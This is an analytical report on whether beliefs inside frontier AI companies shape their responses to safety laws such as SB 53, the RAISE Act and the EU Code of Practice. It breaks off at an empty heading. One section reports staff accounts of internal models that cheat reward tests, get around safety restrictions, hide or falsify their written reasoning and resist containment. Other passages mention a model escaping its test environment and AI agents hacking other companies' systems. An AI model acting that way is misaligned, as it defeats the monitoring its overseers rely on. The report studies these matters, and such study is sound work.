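# Does the Culture Inside AI Companies Affect How They Respond to Safety Regulation?

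## What does the question mean, and which rules does it concern?

A handful of companies train the most capable AI models. In May 2023 the chief executives of three of them, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, signed a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In August 2024 OpenAI wrote to California state senator Scott Wiener to oppose his bill SB 1047, which the California Legislature later said was meant to prevent the catastrophic harms that many experts had warned of. Anthropic, however, concluded that an amended version of the bill would probably do more good than harm.

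Knowing that a company says it fears catastrophe is therefore not enough to predict how it will respond to a proposed law meant to prevent one. The fear may be for show. It may be sincere but held mostly by researchers, who do not write the lobbying letters. Or executives may share it but think a particular bill is a bad one. The causal question is whether the beliefs and values of people inside these companies change how the companies respond to such rules, or whether competition, the business model and the threat of prosecution would have produced the same response with any staff.

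### What the terms cover

An AI company trains and releases AI models, and a frontier AI company trains the most capable ones. Staff are an AI company's employees, excluding its management. AI researchers are people who publish AI research, inside or outside these companies. Most AI researchers who answer surveys work at universities, so their answers are poor evidence of opinion inside OpenAI or Google.

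Internal culture means the beliefs, norms and unwritten incentives that guide how people in a company act, as opposed to its written policies. For example, a company's handbook might allow any engineer to ask for a launch delay on safety grounds, but if the last engineer who did so missed the next promotion, everyone on the team knows not to ask.

Safety culture is the part of internal culture that governs how people notice risks, report them and weigh them against speed and profit. Regulators have begun to write it into rules. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, includes a duty to promote a "healthy risk culture". The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) links this duty to a reasoned and balanced approach to risk among the people responsible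 for managing it. ASIS, an association of security professionals, reports the Commission's examples: leaders who set the tone, incentives against excessive risk-taking, staff with enough independence to assess a model without bias, and internal reporting channels that people use and managers answer. Such a duty makes it harder to tell whether culture affects how a company responds to regulation, because the regulation can also change the culture. A company with good habits and a good compliance record may have acquired the habits because the Code required them.

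Perceived existential risk is how likely a person thinks it is that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable permanent disaster. Someone who puts the chance at 10 per cent perceives ten times the risk of a colleague who puts it at 1 per cent. This estimate is a belief about the world and doesn't settle what anyone ought to do. Individuals hold these beliefs, and their estimates vary within a company. The head of lobbying may give a much higher or lower figure than the typical researcher.

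Safety-motivated regulation means laws or official rules whose main purpose is to prevent catastrophic harm from advanced AI. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, is an example. A copyright rule for AI training data does not count, even if it appears in the same document as safety rules. The EU Code, for example, has a chapter on safety and security, but the text published by artificialintelligenceact.eu also includes commitments on copyright.

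The catastrophes in these laws are far smaller than extinction. According to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), New York's RAISE Act sets its threshold at death or serious injury to more than fifty people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. An executive who dismisses the risk of extinction could still want such a law for fear of an AI-assisted cyberattack. Whether someone supports or opposes one of these laws is therefore weak evidence of how high they think existential risk is.

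### Position, compliance and enforcement by staff

Companies respond to regulation in at least three ways. One is to take a position while a legislature is considering a bill. A company can endorse the bill, oppose it, ask for amendments or keep quiet. Management and its policy team usually decide this, often in private, and the company's public letters may differ from what its lobbyists say in meetings.

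Once the bill is law, the company has to comply, but it can do so to different degrees. The lowest is symbolic compliance, in which a company adopts the visible forms a rule requires without changing the conduct the rule targets. For example, it could publish a long safety document and file every report on time while training and releasing models exactly as before.

Staff can also enforce a rule against their own employer by objecting internally, refusing to approve a release, or taking evidence to a regulator. Both SB 53 and the EU Code contain protections for people who do.

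These responses don't always match. A company may lobby hard against a bill and then follow the law strictly because its lawyers insist on it, while a rival praises the same bill but assigns only two people to compliance. Endorsing a bill is therefore poor evidence that a company will comply with it, and even a clean compliance record is little help in judging whether staff would feel safe reporting a breach.

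### The chain from belief to conduct

If culture does shape the response, the most direct route has four steps, and each link between them can fail independently. Staff believe that AI could be catastrophic, this belief makes them favour rules, their view shifts the company's official position, and the company acts on that position.

A survey could test the step from belief to attitude by asking the same employees how likely they think catastrophe is and which rules they want. A clear association would support the link. The link would fail if worried employees were no keener on regulation than relaxed ones. This is quite possible, because a person can fear AI and also distrust legislators, or believe that the safest outcome is for a careful company to stay ahead. Surveys and open letters are also subject to selection effects, where a pattern comes from who joins, leaves, answers or signs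 rather than from the cause under study. If mainly alarmed employees sign letters, the letters will show alarm regardless of what other employees think.

Staff attitudes may then fail to influence the company's position. The best evidence of influence would be a company changing its position after staff pressed it to, with nothing else important changing at the time, or two companies with similar businesses but different staff taking different positions. If management keeps its position despite petitions and resignations, or if commercial interest alone predicts every company's position, staff appear to have no influence. A founder's beliefs can also create a false impression of influence. A founder who fears catastrophe will tend both to hire people who share the fear and to support safety laws, so staff opinion and company position match although neither caused the other.

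A company may also support a law for commercial reasons. Regulatory capture happens when firms shape rules to serve themselves, for example by burdening smaller rivals. A wish to burden smaller rivals doesn't explain support for the recent American state laws well, since their heaviest duties fall only on developers with revenue above $500 million a year. But a large company might still welcome a mild law in the hope of avoiding a strict one.

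To test whether a company's position on a rule carries over into its conduct, researchers can compare supporters and opponents of the rule that face the same penalty, and check whether the supporters later report more incidents, publish more specific plans or accept more outside testing. In Europe, they can also compare conduct before and after the start of enforcement. According to the *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models applied from 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Careful conduct during that year is hard to explain by fines alone, although companies knew that enforcement was coming. A sudden improvement in August 2026 would suggest that companies were responding to the legal threat.

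Culture can also affect conduct directly, rather than through the company's position on regulation. An engineer who notices that a model has escaped its test environment and reports it the same afternoon improves compliance, whatever the company's lobbyists said about the bill two years before. Finding no effect through the company's position would therefore not show that culture is irrelevant. No test is likely to isolate the effect of culture, because there are perhaps half a dozen frontier AI companies in the West, they differ in many ways at once, and nobody can assign beliefs to their staff at random.

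### The rules

SB 1047 was the strictest of the American measures. The version the legislature passed in August 2024 covered models that took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and more than $100 million to train. Before training began, a developer would have needed a written safety protocol and the ability to shut the model down completely. Later, the developer would also have needed a yearly outside audit. The bill would have forbidden the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which included mass casualties and damage of $500 million or more. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024, objecting that it singled out models by size and cost without regard to how people would use them.

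Newsom then convened a group of experts, whose final report of June 2025 became the basis of SB 53. He signed the bill exactly a year after the veto, according to Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025). The new law relies on safety frameworks rather than a ban on releasing dangerous models. A safety framework is a company's published account of which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Frontier AI companies had already been writing these documents as voluntary commitments, public promises that no law enforces. The press release *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, from the Office of Senator Scott Wiener, presents SB 53 as codifying such promises by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic.

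*Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for company staff from the AI evaluation organisation METR, explains how the codification works. A large developer must publish a framework, and the state can fine it for failing to follow that framework. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Large developers must also send the office regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. Since each company drafts the standard it must meet, a cautious legal department has a reason to keep the draft vague. Internal culture can matter more under a law like this than under one that sets the tests and thresholds itself.

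New York's RAISE Act was first designed separately from California's SB 53 but ended up close to it. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 and the amendment that gave it its final form on 27 March 2026. Wiley notes that it now has the same size thresholds as SB 53 and the same language on frameworks. Developers must report incidents within 72 hours, a much shorter deadline than SB 53's, and that period can start as soon as a developer has grounds to reasonably believe an incident has occurred. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will receive the reports and may write further rules.

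The state laws face federal opposition. In an executive order of 11 December 2025, President Trump directed federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that impede a "minimally burdensome" national standard, according to DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). On 17 November 2026, New York's attorney general, Letitia James, nevertheless announced a dedicated unit to enforce the state's RAISE Act, and registration for large developers is open, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law.

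The European rules cover models trained with less computation and require more of companies. Unless the EU's AI Office grants a waiver, the AI Act's safety duties apply to any company that deploys a model trained with at least 10²⁵ operations (a tenth of the American threshold) in the EU. Signing the Code of Practice is optional, but a company that declines, as Meta did, must show by other adequate means that it meets the Act. Kodama and Chen list what signatories take on: a framework, independent outside evaluators for new frontier models unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe, a recommended minimum of twenty business days for testing before release, and incident reports within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm.

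Enforcement in Europe is recent. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by November the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more detail on recent safety incidents, including how the companies had changed their practices in response. It also describes an open letter urging the EU to follow up its questions with evaluations, removal from the market and fines. According to the letter, the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves.

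The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is voluntary, though Trump called it morally binding. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI. Six companies signed the accord on 29 September 2026: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI (listed as SpaceX in later White House statements). Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control: internal monitoring of models, an internal team to check the monitoring, an external auditor, and an independent committee of the board. On 3 December the White House published deadlines for these measures, but Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

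| Rule | Who it covers | Main duties | Maximum penalty | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (California) | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in training cost | Safety protocol, shutdown capability, yearly audit, no release at unreasonable risk of critical harm | For violations causing harm or an imminent public threat: 10% of the model's training compute cost, then 30% | Not law; governor's veto, 29 September 2024 |
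| SB 53 (California) | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations; heavier duties above $500 million revenue | Published and binding framework, transparency reports, incident reports in 15 days | $1 million per violation | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Same thresholds as SB 53 | Similar to SB 53, with incident reports in 72 hours and registration | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
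| EU Code of Practice | Companies that sign; the AI Act binds the others directly | Framework, outside evaluation, incident reports in 2 to 15 days, healthy risk culture | Under the AI Act: 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Enforcement powers since 2 August 2026 |
| White House Accord | Six signatories | Safety team, external auditor and roadmap for controls by 31 December 2026; minimum control standards by 31 January 2027, with a board review as the aim for the same date | None | Signed 29 September 2026; deadlines pending |

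The penalties under SB 53 and European law differ enough to help separate the effect of culture from that of legal threat. For the smallest company in SB 53's upper tier, with revenue just over $500 million, the maximum fine is about 0.2 per cent of annual revenue per violation. The European maximum is at least fifteen times larger as a share of turnover. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that maximum along with a power to restrict a model's access to the market. If a company does more under SB 53 than the threat of such a small fine could make it do, fear of the fine is a poor explanation, though customers, courts and the press can still hurt the company.

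The Accord carries no legal penalty, but companies still faced political pressure to sign it. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that the signing took place five weeks before the midterm elections, after OpenAI and Anthropic had reported that their AI agents had hacked into other companies' systems. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that month, 73 per cent of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm. Even a company with little or no safety culture would have had good reasons to sign.

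## What do the people who build AI believe about catastrophic risk?

The largest survey of beliefs about catastrophic AI risk covers AI researchers in general, most of whom work at universities. There is much less evidence about staff at frontier AI companies. It consists of one company's internal poll, mainly about economics, some estimates that individuals have published under their own names, and press interviews with mostly anonymous people. These sources give very different impressions of how much people in AI worry about extinction, partly because the people and the questions differ.

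### The University College London survey

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 4,260 AI researchers, which the team at University College London (UCL) believes is the largest of its kind. The team had no list of the world's AI researchers, so they collected 43,325 papers in artificial intelligence, machine learning, computer vision and computational linguistics, posted to an online archive between January 2020 and February 2024. They emailed a random selection of 99,516 of the papers' 165,226 authors and kept the questionnaire open from 20 June to 22 July 2024.

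The paper gives a response rate of 7.6 per cent, which matches the 7,595 people who started the questionnaire. Only 5,318 finished it, and the final sample of 4,260 is about 4.3 per cent of the people invited. Low rates are normal for this kind of survey (a similar one of AI scientists got 8 per cent), but they mean selection effects could be large. The authors accept that people who like answering such questions are probably not typical of the field.

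Seventy-seven per cent of respondents worked at universities or research organisations. The other 23 per cent, fewer than a thousand people, worked in industry or government, and the paper does not report how many of them worked at frontier AI companies. The sample also includes scientists who use AI in other fields and social scientists who study it. The survey therefore covers the wider profession from which AI companies recruit.

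Of these researchers, 87 per cent thought that AI's benefits outweighed its risks or that the two were in balance, and only 9 per cent thought the risks were greater. In a survey of the British public the year before, the figures were 57 and 28 per cent.

The most quoted result comes from an open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The team read 3,718 answers and sorted them by hand into 51 categories, allowing up to three per answer. No worry dominated, and the most common was malicious use (10.6 per cent), followed by misuse (9.9), misinformation (8.8) and the effect on jobs (7.1). Existential risk came to 3.4 per cent (roughly 125 people), which the team rounded to 3.

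The figure depends on how the team defined its categories. It counted answers about keeping AI under human control separately, as "alignment and control" (4 per cent). "Advanced AI" accounted for another 2 per cent and "disempowerment" for 1 per cent. Adding these three to the original figure gives just over 10 per cent at most, since one answer could count in several categories. This broader count would put fear of powerful AI about level with malicious use. But grouping also raises the totals for other worries, and nearly a quarter of answers mentioned some form of misuse or careless use. On either count, most researchers in mid-2024 were more worried about something other than powerful AI.

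O'Donovan and colleagues also asked whether artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually taken to mean AI that matches people at most intellectual tasks, is inevitable, and 51 per cent agreed while 24 per cent disagreed. Of those who agreed, 5 per cent named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1 per cent of those who disagreed. Yet those who agreed were also much more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible. Belief in AGI is presumably more common at frontier AI companies than in university departments, so company staff could easily be more worried about these risks than other researchers and also more eager to develop AI quickly.

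Researchers in firms were more likely than those in universities to think that the public worries too much about AI's risks, and to name hype (7 per cent against 4) or jobs (9 against 7) as their main worry. The paper reports no difference between the sectors on existential risk. But if people outside universities named it at the average rate, only about thirty of them would have done so, and the comparison could have missed a small or moderate difference.

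The survey's questions on regulation were about responsibility and fairness rather than catastrophe, so it is less informative here than its size suggests. Two thirds of respondents agreed that the people who create AI systems should bear responsibility for their effects. Almost all thought that regulators should consider how AI affects different groups, and women felt this more strongly than men. A quarter would let AI companies train models on any publicly available text or images, while more than 65 per cent wanted companies to ask creators' permission or at least let creators opt out. Four per cent named regulation itself as their greatest worry, but that category includes both people who fear too little regulation and people who fear too much.

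Among researchers in industry, 43 per cent wanted companies to need explicit permission to use training data, compared with 47 per cent in universities, a difference that was not significant. So working in industry did not seem to turn researchers against a rule that would cost AI companies a good deal of money. These answers don't show whether the same holds for a law like SB 53. Most respondents also wanted advanced models to be open source. That is hard to reconcile with any safety rule that relies on taking a dangerous model off the market, because a developer cannot recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded.

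### How 5 per cent and 3 per cent can both be right

Before the UCL survey, the best-known figures came from AI Impacts, a research organisation that focuses on existential risk. It surveyed 738 machine-learning researchers in 2022 and 2,778 AI researchers in 2023, whom it found through their papers at major conferences and, in 2023, in journals. Both surveys included a question about the probability of future AI advances "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and the median answer each time was 5 per cent.

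The AI Impacts figure of 5 per cent and the UCL survey's 3 per cent measure different things, so the gap between them doesn't show that researchers have become calmer or that one survey is wrong, as people sometimes assume. The first is the median probability that respondents gave for extinction, and the second is the share of respondents who named it as their greatest worry. Suppose a hundred researchers all think there is a 5 per cent chance that AI will cause extinction, and that it is nearly certain to flood elections with misinformation. All of them might name misinformation as their greatest worry, in which case the median would be 5 per cent and the share zero. If instead three of them put extinction at 50 per cent and named it as their greatest worry, while the other 97 put it at zero, the median would be zero and the share 3 per cent.

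The two results are therefore compatible. Many people in the profession see a real chance of extinction, but few worry about it more than anything else. This is also consistent with the 87 per cent who think the benefits match or exceed the risks. A survey of 2,352 AI scientists by Luye Bao and colleagues, which O'Donovan and colleagues discuss, found that 40.9 per cent saw both high risks and high benefits, about twice the share among the public.

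O'Donovan and colleagues nonetheless think the probability question was a bad one. They argue that it treats AI researchers as experts with special access to the future, which nobody has. They also argue that asking for a forecast captures little of how much researchers disagree or how unsure they are, and leaves no room for people who would frame the risks differently.

Part of this is hard to dispute. AI Impacts also asked some respondents a narrower question, about the chance of extinction from a human failure to control advanced AI. Their median answer was 10 per cent, double the median for extinction from AI advances of any kind, although the narrower event cannot be more likely than the broader one. Answers that change this much with the wording are not careful calculations. AI Impacts did not present them as such when it reported the 2023 survey, and it warned that experts on a subject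 are often poor at forecasting it.

Numerical estimates can still show disagreement if the spread is reported along with the median. In 2023, between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10 per cent chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. The UCL question also leaves out information, because it records only each person's top worry. The size of the risk people perceive probably predicts their support for safety-motivated regulation better than where they rank it among their worries. Someone who believes there is a 5 per cent chance of extinction has a strong reason to want costly precautions, even if they worry more about job losses.

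Both sets of answers are now old. The UCL questionnaire closed in July 2024, and AI systems have since become far more capable and more autonomous. Researchers may have changed their minds in either direction.

In the 2023 survey, researchers who had thought a lot about the question gave a median of 9 per cent for extremely bad outcomes, such as extinction, while those who had thought little about it gave 5 per cent. Thinking about the risk may raise a person's estimate, or people who are already worried may think about it more. Either way, estimates should be higher at a company that hired people already preoccupied with the danger.

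*Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that most of Anthropic's early employees came from the AI safety community, a loose network of researchers and policy experts who work on the risks of advanced AI. In February 2026, 59 leading members of the existential-risk and AI safety communities answered a questionnaire before a summit on existential risk. Their median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25 per cent, five times the AI Impacts figure. People who attend such a summit are likely to be more worried than the rest of the community, so their median is probably higher than that of even Anthropic's first recruits. The company now has more than 5,000 employees, and former employees and others close to it told Nolan that it had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew.

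### What Anthropic's staff expect

Anthropic polled its staff in August 2026 and published the results two months later. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compares the answers of 1,334 employees with those of 10,980 American adults. A Korean summary of the report, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (Park, 2026), describes the method. The staff poll ran from 9 to 12 August and reached every department. The polling firm Morning Consult surveyed the public from 11 to 23 August through an opt-in online panel and weighted the answers to match the adult population. Anthropic did not weight the staff answers. If the company was about as large in August as Nolan reports for November, roughly a quarter of its employees took part.

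Among staff, 91 per cent expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, against 39 per cent of the public. Over half of staff thought AI would by then be able to do at least 80 per cent of their current work, against 5 per cent of American workers. When people's answers were run through Anthropic's model of the economy, the median implied growth rate for 2030 was 17.1 per cent among staff and 5.4 per cent among the public. Some of the gap may come from the format, because the public could choose "don't know" while staff could only answer or skip. Between 12 and 21 per cent of the public chose "don't know", depending on the question, and those answers were left out.

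The questions covered what AI will be able to do, how widely employers will adopt it, how independently it will work, how much time it will save and how easily people who lose their jobs will find new ones. The answers therefore don't measure fear of extinction. Someone who expects a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 may think that AI will cure cancer, escape human control, or both.

The poll is still relevant, because most arguments for extinction risk assume that AI will soon become very capable. Nearly everyone who answered at Anthropic accepts something close to that assumption, while only about half of the researchers in the UCL survey thought AGI inevitable. Staff who accept it have at least one reason for alarm that sceptical academics lack. But researchers in the UCL survey who believed in AGI tended both to worry more and to want faster development, so we cannot infer from the 91 per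 cent what Anthropic's staff believe about extinction.

Sacher and colleagues also found that, among both AI staff and the public, people who expected AI to do more of their own work expected more unemployment, and the link was about equally strong in both groups. On unemployment, at least, the two groups seem to differ more in how capable they expect AI to become than in what they think would follow. If the same were true of extinction, which nobody has tested, expectations about capability would explain much of the difference between AI staff and everyone else.

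### The estimates that staff have published

In September 2026, several people at frontier AI companies said publicly how likely they thought human extinction was, after the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned and wrote that AI developers sincerely fear their technology may wipe out humanity before 2030. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team (alignment means getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend), replied that Coxon was right. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10 per cent, and said that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. His estimate was about future systems, and he called the risk from existing models "low", according to ZMINA's *Anthropic researcher puts risk of AI wiping out humanity at over 10%* (2026), which cites the BBC.

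Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, put the risk at 10 per cent or more, which he called "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* also reports older estimates from company leaders Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk of SpaceX, which has an AI division.

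| Person | Position | Estimate | Event | Period | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger | Staff, Anthropic | Over 10% | AI kills all humans | Next decade | Axios |
| Neel Nanda | Staff, Google DeepMind | At least 10% | Human extinction | Not given | The Jerusalem Post |
| Dario Amodei | Chief executive, Anthropic | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | Not given | Axios |
| Elon Musk | Chief executive, SpaceX | Up to 20% | AI catastrophe | Not given | Axios |

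These numbers are not comparable. Amodei's 25 per cent could include disasters that most people survive, so he may think literal extinction less likely than Hubinger does. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that some people use "doom" for human extinction alone while others include other catastrophes, and that there is no scientific way to work out the odds. People inside AI companies can also use a figure of 10 per cent to express great uncertainty about a technology without precedent. Others gave no number. Julie Steele, of OpenAI's safety team, wrote in a personal capacity that the industry needed to slow down, according to The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it*. Her post shows that she is worried, but not how likely she thinks a catastrophe is.

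Some critics took Hubinger's post for marketing, because saying a product might end the world makes it sound powerful, and Anthropic was weeks away from selling shares to the public. But the statements also worked against the interests of the company and, in Coxon's case, his own. David Sacks, who chairs the President's council of science advisers, called for the share sale to be paused until someone had investigated Coxon's claims. Coxon told Axios that he had left two months before his shares in the company would have vested. Insincerity is therefore a weak explanation, at least for him. A sincere belief about the risk can affect company conduct even if it is wrong.

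It is much harder to establish how well the people who published estimates or warnings in September represent their colleagues. Most were safety researchers, who chose the job because they were worried or became worried while doing it, and their position gets them heard. An engineer who thinks the risk is negligible has little reason to post that on the day a colleague's warning reaches millions of readers, and doing so might annoy coworkers. Others may stay silent because they fear their employer or have no opinion.

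Published estimates of catastrophic risk are weak evidence of what an AI company's staff believe overall. Suppose that 50 people at a company with 5,000 staff announce an estimate of 20 per cent. If everyone else privately agrees, the company-wide average is 20 per cent. If everyone else thinks the chance is half a per cent, the average is about 0.7 per cent. The public record would be the same in both cases. The open letter of July 2026 on pacing AI development, with roughly 1,400 signatures from staff across the frontier companies, does not fill the gap, because people signed it to support a policy, not to estimate a risk.

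A few insiders have tried to describe their colleagues' views. According to The Next Web, Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic safety team, wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause extinction and that more senior employees were generally more concerned. In the post that TechSpot quotes, Coxon wrote that many at OpenAI had "not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while Anthropic's staff understood the stakes but felt locked in a race. Coxon is one of the few people who have worked at both companies, though he had been at Anthropic for only about four months. Both accounts are informed impressions, and they depend on which colleagues each writer spent time with.

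If Marks is right about seniority, the company-wide average may matter less than the views of senior people, who have more say over a company's position on a bill. A company whose workforce is relaxed on average could still take an alarmed position if its leaders are alarmed. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) similarly quotes Coxon as saying that many executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press but express fear in private.

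### Doubts about releasing the strongest models

On 24 November 2026, the news site Axios published *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), a report based on accounts from more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said many employees no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models, which had been difficult and perhaps impossible to contain or control in internal tests.

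The sources gave technical reasons. Companies train models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and earns rewards for passing tests. More capable models are also better at earning rewards by cheating, which can include getting around safety restrictions. Researchers had been catching this cheating by reading the reasoning a model writes out before it acts, but the sources said the newest internal models sometimes hide that reasoning or write a misleading version of it.

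Some staff thought the problems could be fixed, while others wanted companies to stop training new models entirely. Some favoured keeping future frontier models for internal use only. California's SB 53 would still cover those models, because its reporting duties extend to internal use. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company. OpenAI pointed to new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

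Multiple employees of frontier AI companies also told Mills that executives had become out of touch with the severity of the risks, and some feared that executives would put profit first. This is hard to reconcile with Marks's view that concern rises with seniority. He may have used "senior" to mean experienced researchers, not top management. Or executives may be as afraid as their staff but think stopping would be worse, because a less careful rival would carry on. That would look much like being out of touch to an employee who wants a pause.

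The report is stronger evidence of what staff believe than a single resignation, but weaker than a survey. Although two dozen sources are a lot for a news story, they are very few for two companies with thousands of employees, and people who want a model held back have more reason to call a journalist than people who are content to release it. "Many employees" could mean forty or two thousand. Wanting a model held back also doesn't imply a fear of extinction. An employee might worry only that the model would help criminals break into banks, which is closer to the harms that current laws address.

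No published survey appears to have asked the staff of a frontier AI company, as a group, how likely they think extinction is. Anthropic collected 1,334 answers to its August poll in four days, so such a survey would be practical. A useful survey would specify the event and the period, guarantee anonymity, and report the answers of policy staff and senior management separately from those of researchers. There is good evidence that some influential people at Anthropic and Google DeepMind put the risk at 10 per cent or more, but almost none about what the people who write the lobbying letters think.

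## Do they want regulation, and does fear of catastrophe predict it?

In the most direct recent survey, a majority of American AI experts worried more that the government would regulate AI too little than too much. It is much less clear whether the experts who fear catastrophe are the ones who want regulation. Nearly every survey has measured either fear of catastrophe or attitudes to regulation, and the few that come close to measuring both did not cover safety laws. None of them has separate results for staff at frontier AI companies.

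### What researchers want

The baseline is a survey from autumn 2019, three years before ChatGPT. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) reports the answers of 524 researchers who had published at one of two leading machine-learning conferences, 17 per cent of the 3,030 emailed. Sixty-eight per cent wanted AI safety to have a higher priority. A similar survey in 2016 found 47 per cent, but it defined safety differently, so the definition may explain some of the rise.

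The broad 2019 definition covered making AI systems more robust, more trustworthy and better at doing what their operators intend. A researcher could want all of that because a self-driving car had misread a road sign, without ever having thought about extinction. Laws weren't part of the question either, so someone who wanted more research grants for safety would have given the same answer as someone who wanted a licensing agency.

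Zhang and colleagues came closer to the subject of regulation by asking researchers which organisations they would trust to shape advanced AI in the public interest. The scale ran from 0 (no trust at all) to 3 (a great deal). Each respondent rated five organisations chosen at random, so most scores come from about a hundred people. The public's scores come from a 2018 survey with similar questions.

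| Organisation | AI researchers, 2019 | US public, 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Non-governmental scientific organisations | 2.12 | 1.35 |
| Intergovernmental research organisations, such as CERN | 2.08 | 1.30 |
| European Union | 1.98 | No figure |
| United Nations | 1.74 | 1.06 |
| OpenAI | 1.50 | No figure |
| Microsoft | 1.43 | 1.26 |
| DeepMind | 1.37 | No figure |
| Google | 1.35 | 1.20 |
| US government | 0.94 | 1.05 |
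| US military (researchers working in the US only) | 0.73 | 1.56 |
| Facebook | 0.58 | 0.78 |

Researchers trusted the US government about half as much as the EU, and less than OpenAI, Microsoft, DeepMind and Google. The two dozen or so respondents with first degrees from American universities also rated the EU higher (1.64 against 1.08), so European loyalty doesn't explain all of the gap. A researcher with these views could want strict rules and still oppose a bill in Congress. The company scores are probably out of date, since OpenAI had announced its move away from non-profit status only six months before the survey.

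Distrust of the US government does not seem to make academics want the industry to regulate itself. Axios asked 213 computer science professors at leading American universities who should regulate AI (*Exclusive survey*, 2023). The most common choice was a federal agency (37 per cent), followed by a global organisation or treaty (22 per cent) and Congress (16 per cent). Three per cent chose the private sector.

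The Pew Research Center asked about this most directly in the second half of 2024, when it surveyed people on whether they worried more that the US government would go too far in regulating AI or not far enough. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) reports that 56 per cent of 1,013 experts worried more about too little regulation, as did about six in ten of 5,410 American adults. Pew found its experts among authors and speakers at 21 AI conferences, which covered business, policy and ethics as well as technical research, so some of these experts had probably never trained a model. Pew had no reliable figures on the whole profession with which to weight the experts' answers, so the results represent only those who replied.

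Fifty-one per cent of the public were more concerned than excited about AI's growing use in daily life, compared with 15 per cent of the experts. If general worry about AI were the main reason for wanting regulation, the public should have wanted it far more than the experts did, but support differed by only a few points. Experts may have other reasons for wanting regulation, such as knowing how often the systems fail. This comparison is only between groups, so within each group the people who are worried may still be the ones who most want regulation.

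In a chapter of the same study, *Views of risks, opportunities and regulation of AI* (2025), Pew reports that 53 per cent of experts had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively. One academic said of congressional hearings on AI that "they don't understand it at all", but still thought regulation very important. A similar share of experts, 55 per cent, lacked confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly. That share was 60 per cent among university experts and 39 per cent among those at private companies, but the two groups held similar views on the government's ability to regulate.

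*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) reports another 2024 survey, which asked 582 AI researchers and 825 American adults about AI that could have experiences of its own, such as seeing a colour or feeling pain. Sixty-six per cent of the public agreed that governments should regulate such systems now, compared with 41 per cent of researchers, while 40 per cent of researchers disagreed. This gap doesn't show that researchers are much less keen on regulation in general. The median researcher thought there was a 1 per cent chance that any AI of this kind existed yet, and many people who support safety testing for today's models might see no hurry to regulate something they think is decades away. Seventy-eight per cent of the researchers rejected the idea that governments should never regulate it.

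Sixty-eight per cent of the researchers thought developers should start putting safeguards in place now, 27 points more than wanted immediate regulation. Some apparently want early action but would rather leave it to developers, though the statement about safeguards did not specify the risks. Dreksler and colleagues could not tell whether supporters of regulation were worried about harm to people, harm to AI systems, or neither in particular. They recommend a separate survey of the researchers who build frontier systems.

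### The poll of Californian tech workers

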